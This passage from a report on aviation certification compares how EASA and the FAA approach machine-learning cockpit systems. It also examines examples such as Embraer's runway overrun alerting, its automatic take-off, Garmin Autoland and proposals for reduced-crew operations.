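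The permanent rules have to fit the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in many industries. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules on AI that performs a safety function must take them into account. EASA therefore has less freedom than the FAA to wait for experience before it writes general rules.

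EASA planned to write a general framework and compliance guidance first, and then adapt the rules for each part of aviation. It published the framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness". The framework covers levels 1 and 2, and includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model is trained to find patterns in unlabelled data. The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 covers only supervised learning, so an applicant with an unsupervised model would need to propose another detailed method.

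EASA told Halldale that under the proposal, organisations would also have to monitor systems after approval by setting measurable performance indicators, looking for departures from them, and keeping records for investigators. This could reveal gradual changes, such as a neural network performing worse as its camera's lens ages. But someone would have to establish afterwards what the network should have detected, because a network that misses an aircraft does not record the miss.

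Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses or its second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The second proposal will apply the framework to individual fields such as aircraft certification. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that EASA had planned it for 2026. Until EASA finishes both stages, special conditions will remain the practical route to approval for an aircraft system.

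The third concept paper, proposed on 3 June 2026, goes beyond the draft rules. It covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from facts and logical rules instead of numbers learned from examples. Engineers can read a symbolic system's rules, which avoids some of the difficulties of a neural network, but hundreds of rules may still interact unexpectedly. The paper also explores level 3, including operations where the responsible person is somewhere else or not present at all. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

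Approval at level 3 could come long after the guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at level 3B until 2050.

Even the first level 1 approvals seem to be late. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework made one possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. The likely candidates were systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

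EASA does not appear to have announced an approval of either kind. Its September 2026 paper lists its guidance, research and draft rules but mentions no approved aircraft system, and still describes assistance to aircrew as something the industry is exploring. EASA could have approved a system without publicity, but both the agency and the manufacturer would have good reason to announce the first approval.

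### One product and two regulators

Suppose a company wants approval in both markets for the camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilots. The network stops learning before approval. The hazard assessment finds that a missed aircraft would be a major failure condition, because the pilots are also looking out of the window, so the network needs DAL C. EASA would probably put it at level 1A. A rough comparison of the two routes looks like this:

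| | FAA | EASA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First formal step | Agree on an issue paper | Agree on a special condition and a certification review item |
| Starting point for the evidence | Existing equipment rules and discussion with the FAA | Existing equipment rules and the published concept papers |
| Main evidence about the network | Requirements for its precision, expected error, sensitivity and so on, and proof that the installed system meets them | Records and tests from each stage of learning assurance, from the data to the installed model |
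| What pilots need to understand | The usual rules on cockpit equipment | Those rules, plus objectives on explaining the network's output |
| Ethics | Only where it affects safety | A separate assessment |
| What the next applicant can use | Little, until the FAA publishes general policy | The published objectives, and eventually the rules |

Collins's issue paper would give the company some idea of what to submit to the FAA, but it would not be enough for approval. At DAL C, the company and the FAA would also have to agree on a useful substitute for structural coverage.

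In Europe the company would know more at the start but would have more subjects to cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation that EASA wants. Engineers and assessors need to understand why the network behaves as it does, and pilots need information they can use in flight. When the system draws a box around another aircraft, the explanation for the pilot might be only the aircraft's distance and how recently the camera detected it. EASA also expects the system to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

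The company could use much of the same evidence for both regulators. If the network detects 99 per cent of aircraft in a well-designed test, the company can report the result to the FAA as precision and to EASA as performance on the test set. But a change requested by one regulator can invalidate evidence already given to the other. Suppose EASA's reviewers notice that the training images contain too few aircraft against snow, and the company adds more and retrains the network. It then has to repeat the tests and show the FAA the new results, because the earlier ones came from a different network. A small repair to conventional software would usually invalidate less of the evidence.

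### The complaint about duplicated work

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate processes would raise costs so much that companies might not use machine learning in aircraft. They don't estimate the cost, and they work for companies that would pay it. But the retraining example suggests the problem is real and could be worse for a neural network than for conventional software.

They suggest that the two regulators review some projects together from the beginning, so that a company hears both sets of objections before it trains the final version. They also want the regulators to accept each other's findings under the existing bilateral agreement, and to recognise the ARP6983/ED-324 standard when it is finished. Until then, they advise companies to build machine-learning components that meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter. This advice is sensible where the requirements differ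 only in strictness, but it doesn't help if the FAA finds records of the training process unconvincing.

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings and to judge a model by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model itself. In its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, it also argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than conventional equipment that poses the same risk.

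A regulator can reasonably apply the same safety requirements to a trained network and a conventional program, but it may need additional tests to be equally confident in the network, which is harder to inspect. EASA's learning assurance is an attempt to supply this additional evidence, and it necessarily involves examining the model.

In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonise approval routes for advanced technology and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). Their leaders will review progress regularly, and the next joint conference is in June 2027. In the announcement, the agencies did not say whether the FAA would accept learning assurance or whether EASA would accept the FAA's characteristics of a trained model, which is what an applicant with a neural network most needs to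 know.

### General rules first, or single projects first

The main advantage of writing general rules first is that a company can find out what evidence it needs before it spends years building a product. The Aerospace Commission complained in 2002 that companies dealing with the FAA often could not find this out in advance. General rules also apply equally to all applicants, and anyone can comment on a draft, whereas an issue paper is a private agreement between the FAA and one company.

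A regulator risks writing the wrong requirement into its rules. If EASA had required companies to use one of the misleading measures of generalisation that the MLEAP researchers tested, they might have picked worse networks to comply. EASA reduces this risk by keeping its objectives fairly general and leaving detailed methods to guidance and industry standards, which are easier to change.

Companies on the 2025 panel preferred to learn from individual projects. The panel's moderator, who had spent 20 years at the FAA, contrasted working from concrete examples with trying to regulate every possibility in advance. Ford argued that regulators should judge a feature by what it does and how it affects safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. Jon Damush, the head of uAvionix, pointed to a phrase used throughout FAA regulations, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which leaves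 room for new kinds of proof.

This approach can reveal practical problems that nobody would notice while drafting a rule. But it is slow. The cruise-level function alone took over a year, and each project needs time from FAA staff who understand machine learning. By mid-2024 the agency had hired a chief adviser on the subject and several certification specialists with AI experience.

The first projects are also the easiest, and regulators may learn little from them about the hard ones. Airlines would probably tolerate a network that recommended a poor cruise level once in 1,000 hours. Years of satisfactory service would then show that the network was useful, but not that the same development methods could produce one that was dangerously wrong less than once in ten million hours. The FAA would need some projects chosen because they are difficult, perhaps with the network's output hidden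 from the pilots, before it could write convincing policy for critical functions.

On balance, EASA's published objectives give applicants a better starting point, and real projects are the best way to find out whether systems that meet those objectives are safe. The two approaches are compatible, since EASA is already testing its guidance on projects and the FAA intends to write general policy eventually.

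### What neither regulator accepts yet

EASA will initially refuse any machine-learning component at DAL A or B. The FAA has not announced the same formal limit, but it is starting with minor functions. In 2024, the FAA thought that harmonised methods for highly critical learned models might be possible in three to five years, or between mid-2027 and mid-2029, if industry and governments did focused research. In its June 2026 review, it still called for significant advances. As SAE International and EUROCAE described the ARP6983/ED-324 standard to the FAA, its first issue stops at DAL C, so it would not provide methods for these models either.

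Both regulators also rule out, for now, models that keep learning in service. The FAA objects that nobody can check every version of a model that keeps changing, so an applicant would have to show that the learning itself is safe. It thinks this may require new regulations, such as rules requiring continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and gives the work a low priority.

A calculation shows how quickly the evidence would go out of date. Suppose 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, or about 8,200 hours a day altogether, and all use a shared model that changes every night. After a day without failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on that version's failure rate is:

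3 ÷ 8,200 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

That is 37 times the limit for a major failure condition, and the fleet gets a new version the next morning. If each aircraft learned separately, a version would fly for only about eight hours before it changed. An applicant could argue that each change is too small to matter, but would need a way to prove it, because a small change in a network's weights can occasionally reverse its output.

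Companies can already collect data in flight, train an improved model on the ground and submit it as a new version. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, told the 2025 panel that he hoped for "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", in which companies could update a model periodically without fully recertifying it. The FAA agrees that the checks on an update should be proportional to the risk, but has not said how much of the original evidence a company would have to produce again.

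## Proposed systems: decision aids, automatic take-off and landing, and smaller crews

Companies are proposing cockpit systems that range from software for comparing diversion airports to equipment that would let one of the two pilots sleep during cruise. A system that does more of the pilot's work doesn't necessarily contain more machine learning. Embraer's automatic take-off and Garmin's emergency landing systems both fly the aircraft but appear to be conventional software, while another Embraer product that only warns the pilots contains neural networks.

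### A warning from neural networks

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer developed the Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) for its E2 family of regional jets. It warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, describes it as level 1 AI that can't move the controls. Its neural networks stopped learning before approval, and Embraer chose them because they calculate quickly and need little memory.

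The calculation behind any such warning includes a stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

An aircraft that touches down at 130 knots (67 metres per second) and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 1,100 metres to stop. If it slows by only 1.5 metres per second every second on a wet runway, it needs about 1,500 metres. If 1,300 metres of runway remain at touchdown, the crew should get a warning only in the second case. A network could reproduce its designers' calculation exactly and still fail to warn the crew if the runway were more slippery than the designers assumed.

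If the system fails to warn the crew, they are no worse off than in an older aircraft, unless they have come to rely on the system. A false warning may make them abandon a good landing. Engineers can presumably check the networks against a slower conventional calculation, as with Collins's cruise-level function.

ANAC wrote a special condition for the system and approved it. EASA then certified it, according to Aviación al Día's *Embraer E-Jet E2 Aircraft Receive EASA Certification for ROAAS Technology* (2026). This looks like the first level 1 approval that EASA's AI programme manager had expected in 2025. But EASA's September 2026 paper on AI doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the agency assessed the networks under its AI objectives.

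### Helping the crew decide

Many airline pilots make difficult decisions with a method called FORDEC. They gather the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, decide, execute the decision and check the result. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is meant to help with the early steps. Ryan reports that it organises operational information, compares options and identifies uncertainty. Kairós says that the crew can trace the system's reasoning and remains in charge of the decision.

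FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a contest at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so a medal would be evidence that they liked the idea, but not that the system's advice is usually right.

Suppose a passenger falls ill and the crew asks an aid of this kind to compare three airports. For each, it needs eight facts, such as the runway length, the wind and the fuel left on arrival. If each fact is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent:

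probability that all 24 facts are right = 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

About one comparison in five would contain an error. Many of these errors would not change the recommendation, and the pilots could catch others if the screen showed the source and age of each figure. They would find it much harder to notice that the aid had left out the best airport, because traceable reasoning only helps them check the options that the software compared.

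A language model would let pilots question such an aid in ordinary words. But a language model composes its answer word by word from patterns learned in training, so it can state a runway length as fluently when it hasn't looked it up as when it has. It may also answer differently when a pilot rephrases the question. Developers can reduce these risks by limiting the model to interpreting the pilot's request and summarising the results, while conventional software fetches the weather and calculates the fuel. The pilots could check the summary against the figures, although a summary can still omit an important figure.

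The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 would not help a company get a language model approved, because it covers only systems that learn from labelled examples. Developers usually train language models to predict the next word in ordinary text, then refine them by reinforcement learning. Engineers would also have trouble defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, because they can't specify the range of questions a worried pilot might ask as they would a range of altitudes.

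A company could also avoid part of the certification process by putting its aid on the tablets pilots already carry. The airline would then need permission to use it, but the aid might never count as aircraft equipment. A wrong diversion is just as dangerous whether the advice appears on a tablet or a built-in display, so regulators would have good reason to ask for similar evidence of safety.

In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots used a digital assistant called AIR-DA in a cockpit simulator, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. Collins Aerospace developed it with Boeing in a European research project. The researchers wanted to learn how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it enough, how it helps in each phase of flight, and how it affects their workload and awareness.

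A safety case would also need a trial in which the assistant sometimes gives bad advice. Even if all 21 pilots rejected the bad advice, up to 13 per cent of pilots in general might still accept it, so a larger trial would have to follow.

### Embraer's automatic take-off

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the mid-1960s, mainly so that airlines could operate in poor visibility. Pilots still take off by hand. Embraer's Auto Takeoff System would automate takeoff on the E195-E2, which seats up to 146 passengers. The company first called it the Embraer Enhanced Takeoff System (E2TS), the name the FAA uses.

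Embraer's automatic take-off system for the E195-E2 engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position. The pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline during the roll, with some automatic rudder assistance. At a precalculated speed, the system raises the nose (rotation), then controls pitch and bank in the initial climb. It also takes over directional control once the aircraft is airborne, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*.

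Embraer's main argument is that software rotates more consistently than people do. The distance the aircraft has rolled by then is:

distance = rotation speed² ÷ (2 × acceleration)

An aircraft that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and rotates at 140 knots rolls about 1,300 metres before rotating. Each extra knot adds about 19 metres. If an airline has to allow for pilots who rotate up to 5 knots late, but for only 1 knot with the automatic system, then with that system it can plan on about 75 metres less runway or carry more weight from the same runway.

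A shorter take-off is worth money at airports with short runways, such as Key West in Florida. The American airline Avelo ordered 50 of the aircraft in September 2025, with rights to buy 50 more, and cited the system as one reason (Ryan (2026), in *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*). But an airline that uses all of the saved distance to carry more weight does not make its take-offs safer.

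To approve Embraer's automated take-off system, the FAA has to decide how to handle rules that assume a pilot raises the nose and that allow for differences in how pilots do it. The special conditions it proposed on 27 October 2026 would instead require Embraer to account for the largest error in rotation speed that inaccurate sensors and the system's tolerances could cause. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* that Embraer applied for the change in 2021, so a function that is fairly easy to define took five years to reach this stage.

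ANAC's special condition, from September, requires Embraer to calculate the take-off distance with one engine failed and the rotation speed wrong by the maximum expected amount. The result must not exceed the distance in the flight manual. The condition also covers take-offs with both engines working and prohibits unsafe flight characteristics. Charpentreau (2026) notes in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* that the requirement could also apply to other aircraft under the resolution.

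Embraer announced ANAC's approval on 30 November 2026, three days after the FAA's deadline for comments. Embraer still needs the FAA's approval before airlines can use the system in the United States. The system does not appear to use machine learning. Embraer calls it software-based, and the special conditions deal with speeds and distances, not training data.

These conditions cover a system working within its tolerances. Failures come under the general safety rule, 25.1309. If the nose does not rise when it should, the pilots have to notice and pull back on the controls, and at 140 knots each second of delay uses more than 70 metres of runway. The system starts rotation at a set airspeed, and the pilots use the same speed to check that it has acted on time. If the airspeed reading is wrong and nothing compares it with an independent sensor, the system may rotate the aircraft late while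 the pilots see nothing unusual.

The crew supervises the take-off and intervenes if necessary. AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification* reports that ANAC's staff watched tests in crosswinds. Because the system imitates the manual procedure, Embraer expects pilots to need only simple training (Warwick, in *Embraer Develops Training Plan To Support Automatic Takeoff Capability*). That seems reasonable for the first pilots, who have rotated by hand thousands of times, but less so for a pilot who has rarely done it and has to take over on a short runway.

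### Landing when the pilot can't

Garmin Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft, many of which fly with one pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a red button. The system also engages if the pilot has not touched anything for some time or if the cabin loses pressure. It then:

1. chooses an airport and flies there;
2. broadcasts messages to controllers and other pilots;
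3. lowers the flaps and landing gear;
4. lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

A pilot who recovers from incapacitation can switch off Garmin Autoland. Garmin first obtained certification for the system in May 2020, when the FAA had no agreed way to approve a trained neural network, so it is almost certainly conventional software. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but only one had used it in a recorded emergency (Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

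In that emergency, on 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system took over. Both were fit to fly, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, so they left the system engaged and watched, ready to take over. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, Garmin confirms that this was the system's first use from start to finish in a real emergency.

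The system flew the aircraft well, but its radio messages were wrong. It announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to others, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Nobody was hurt, and clearing the airport was sensible anyway, but the software had treated low cabin pressure as a sign that the pilots were unconscious. The operator also called the system all-or-nothing, so the pilots couldn't easily keep the automatic flying and turn off the rest.

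One success in an emergency is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A system that worked in only one emergency out of 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in its first, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

But an emergency system doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as one that lands on every flight. Take ten million hours of flying with a single pilot, and suppose that:

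- the pilot becomes incapacitated ten times, and the aircraft always crashes without the system;
- the system lands safely in nine of the ten cases;
- it also engages 100 times when nobody needs it, and one such case in 1,000 ends in a crash.

The system prevents nine crashes and adds 0.1, so it is well worth having even though it fails one time in ten. If the owners used it for every landing, with one landing per hour, and it crashed only once in a million landings, it would cause ten crashes in the same ten million hours, more than the nine it prevents in emergencies.

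The comparison is different again on an airliner, because if one pilot is incapacitated, the other can normally land. The system would help mainly in the very rare case that both were incapacitated, as on Helios 522. But if a manufacturer used the system to justify removing the second pilot, it would have to show that the system could replace that pilot.

Airbus tested some of the technology in a project called ATTOL, which ended in 2020. An A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image-recognition software. Airbus used most of the roughly 500 flights to collect video for developing the software. Six flights tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings went perfectly, the true failure rate could have been almost one in ten.

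Airbus announced tests of a second system, DragonFly, in January 2023. In a simulated crew incapacitation, an A350 planned a diversion that accounted for weather and terrain, and communicated with controllers and the airline.

Airbus's camera landings would be harder to approve than Garmin's system. A network whose error could make an airliner crash would need DAL A, and regulators have no accepted method for approving a network at that level. An emergency system could avoid the problem by always diverting to an airport where a conventional autopilot can land by radio beam. But there may be no such airport within reach, which is when the camera would be most useful and hardest to replace with a conventional backup.

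### One pilot awake in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on any jet airliner. Very long flights carry three or four so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which the aircraft would carry only two pilots, and one would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operation, with one pilot for the whole flight, would be a later step.

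The manufacturers argue that automation already does much of the work during cruise. They would add procedures, training and equipment to monitor the pilot's health, reduce workload and keep the aircraft safe if the pilot collapsed. The idea appeals to airlines because they would need fewer pilots. Reuters reported in June 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus to introduce it on the A350 and hoped to begin in 2025.

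The best argument for letting one pilot fly alone for longer is that pilots already do so for short periods. Under an accepted practice called controlled rest, one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would extend this considerably, leaving the other pilot alone for two to two and a half hours, usually with the resting pilot outside the cockpit.

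EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether having one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines published studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an A320 simulator, studied fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, studied normal flight and failures. The researchers then compared what two pilots do with what one could do in situations ranging from a routine radio call to a fire.

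#### Noticing that a pilot is unfit

In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a pilot's subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras can measure how far the eyelids have closed, but sunglasses and changing light may interfere. Software could also check for illogical commands, though a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods in the cruise.

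Complete incapacitation is rare. The researchers put the probability at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. Suppose that this is a rate per hour, that it takes ten minutes to find the problem and get the other pilot to the controls, and that something requiring immediate action happens once in 10,000 hours:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × (10 ÷ 60) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

This is far below the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, provided the autopilot keeps flying. Drowsiness is a much bigger problem, because it is common. If a lone pilot is too drowsy to respond properly for 5 per cent of the time:

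0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

A second pilot who was also drowsy 5 per cent of the time would reduce this by a factor of up to 20, or by less if both pilots got tired at the same time.

The 5 per cent is invented, but the experiments give reason for concern. Four-fifths of the crews in the A320 simulator reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and the pilots flying also reported boredom. These are self-reports from a small experiment. Pilots in ordinary two-person crews get tired too, and in the survey many described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. The researchers found no good evidence on how hours alone in a cockpit affect fatigue.

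#### Waking the other pilot

A person who has just woken up can think and react poorly for up to 35 minutes. The experimenters told the woken pilots to take no part in decisions for 15 minutes. Most pilots found the rule hard to follow, and several considered it unrealistic in an emergency, particularly if the captain had been the one asleep.

The experiment nevertheless found no effect of recent sleep on crew performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well as normal operations. But the resting pilot had already returned to the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how a pilot would perform after being woken by the fire. Crews also said that it was difficult to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

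Loss of cabin pressure leaves pilots the least time to respond. At 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The King Air's pilots were awake and had masks within reach, but a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time. The researchers could not establish that this was feasible.

#### Workload and cross-checking

When nothing went wrong, the lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. A complex failure could make it high, though this varied considerably between crews. When a passenger became ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. These results support the manufacturers' claim that one pilot can manage a normal cruise, but give less support to the idea that that pilot will reliably recognise when the situation is becoming too much for one person.

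In the A350 experiment, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through FORDEC together. One case can't establish an error rate, but it clearly shows what a second pilot contributes. Almost all the participants worried about losing this cross-check, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace it for every decision.

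The pilot flying also has to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours. A pilot who can't wait has to hand control to someone who may have just woken up.

#### What the study settled

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They did not conclude that it is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. They also could not say whether more chances to sleep would leave pilots better rested for the landing, a possible advantage of the proposal.

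The researchers expected little economic benefit while the limits on pilots' working hours stay the same. Airlines would gain most by using two pilots on flights that now need three, but those flights may be too long for two under the present limits. If regulators extended the limits, pilots would be more tired, and the safety assessment would have to account for that.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) said that the idea of smaller crews had stalled for the time being, FLYER reported. In *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them. The American pilots' union, ALPA, reprinted *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an article by the aviation medicine specialists Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025). It describes the two-pilot cockpit as one of the main protections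 against risk. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the study that EASA commissioned raises many of the same safety objections.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). In June 2025 it paused the work, saying it needed more research and new technology before continuing (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). It wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor their health, recognise security threats and provide automatic safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

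Some of these systems, such as a camera that detects when a pilot's eyes are closing, would probably use machine learning. A manufacturer might also offer a decision aid like FOR-DEC AI to catch a wrong choice of airport. With two pilots awake, the aid is an additional check, and its failure might be classified as minor or major. If it replaced the second pilot's check, its failure could be much more serious, and the same software might need a level of assurance that neither the FAA nor EASA yet knows how to establish for a trained model.
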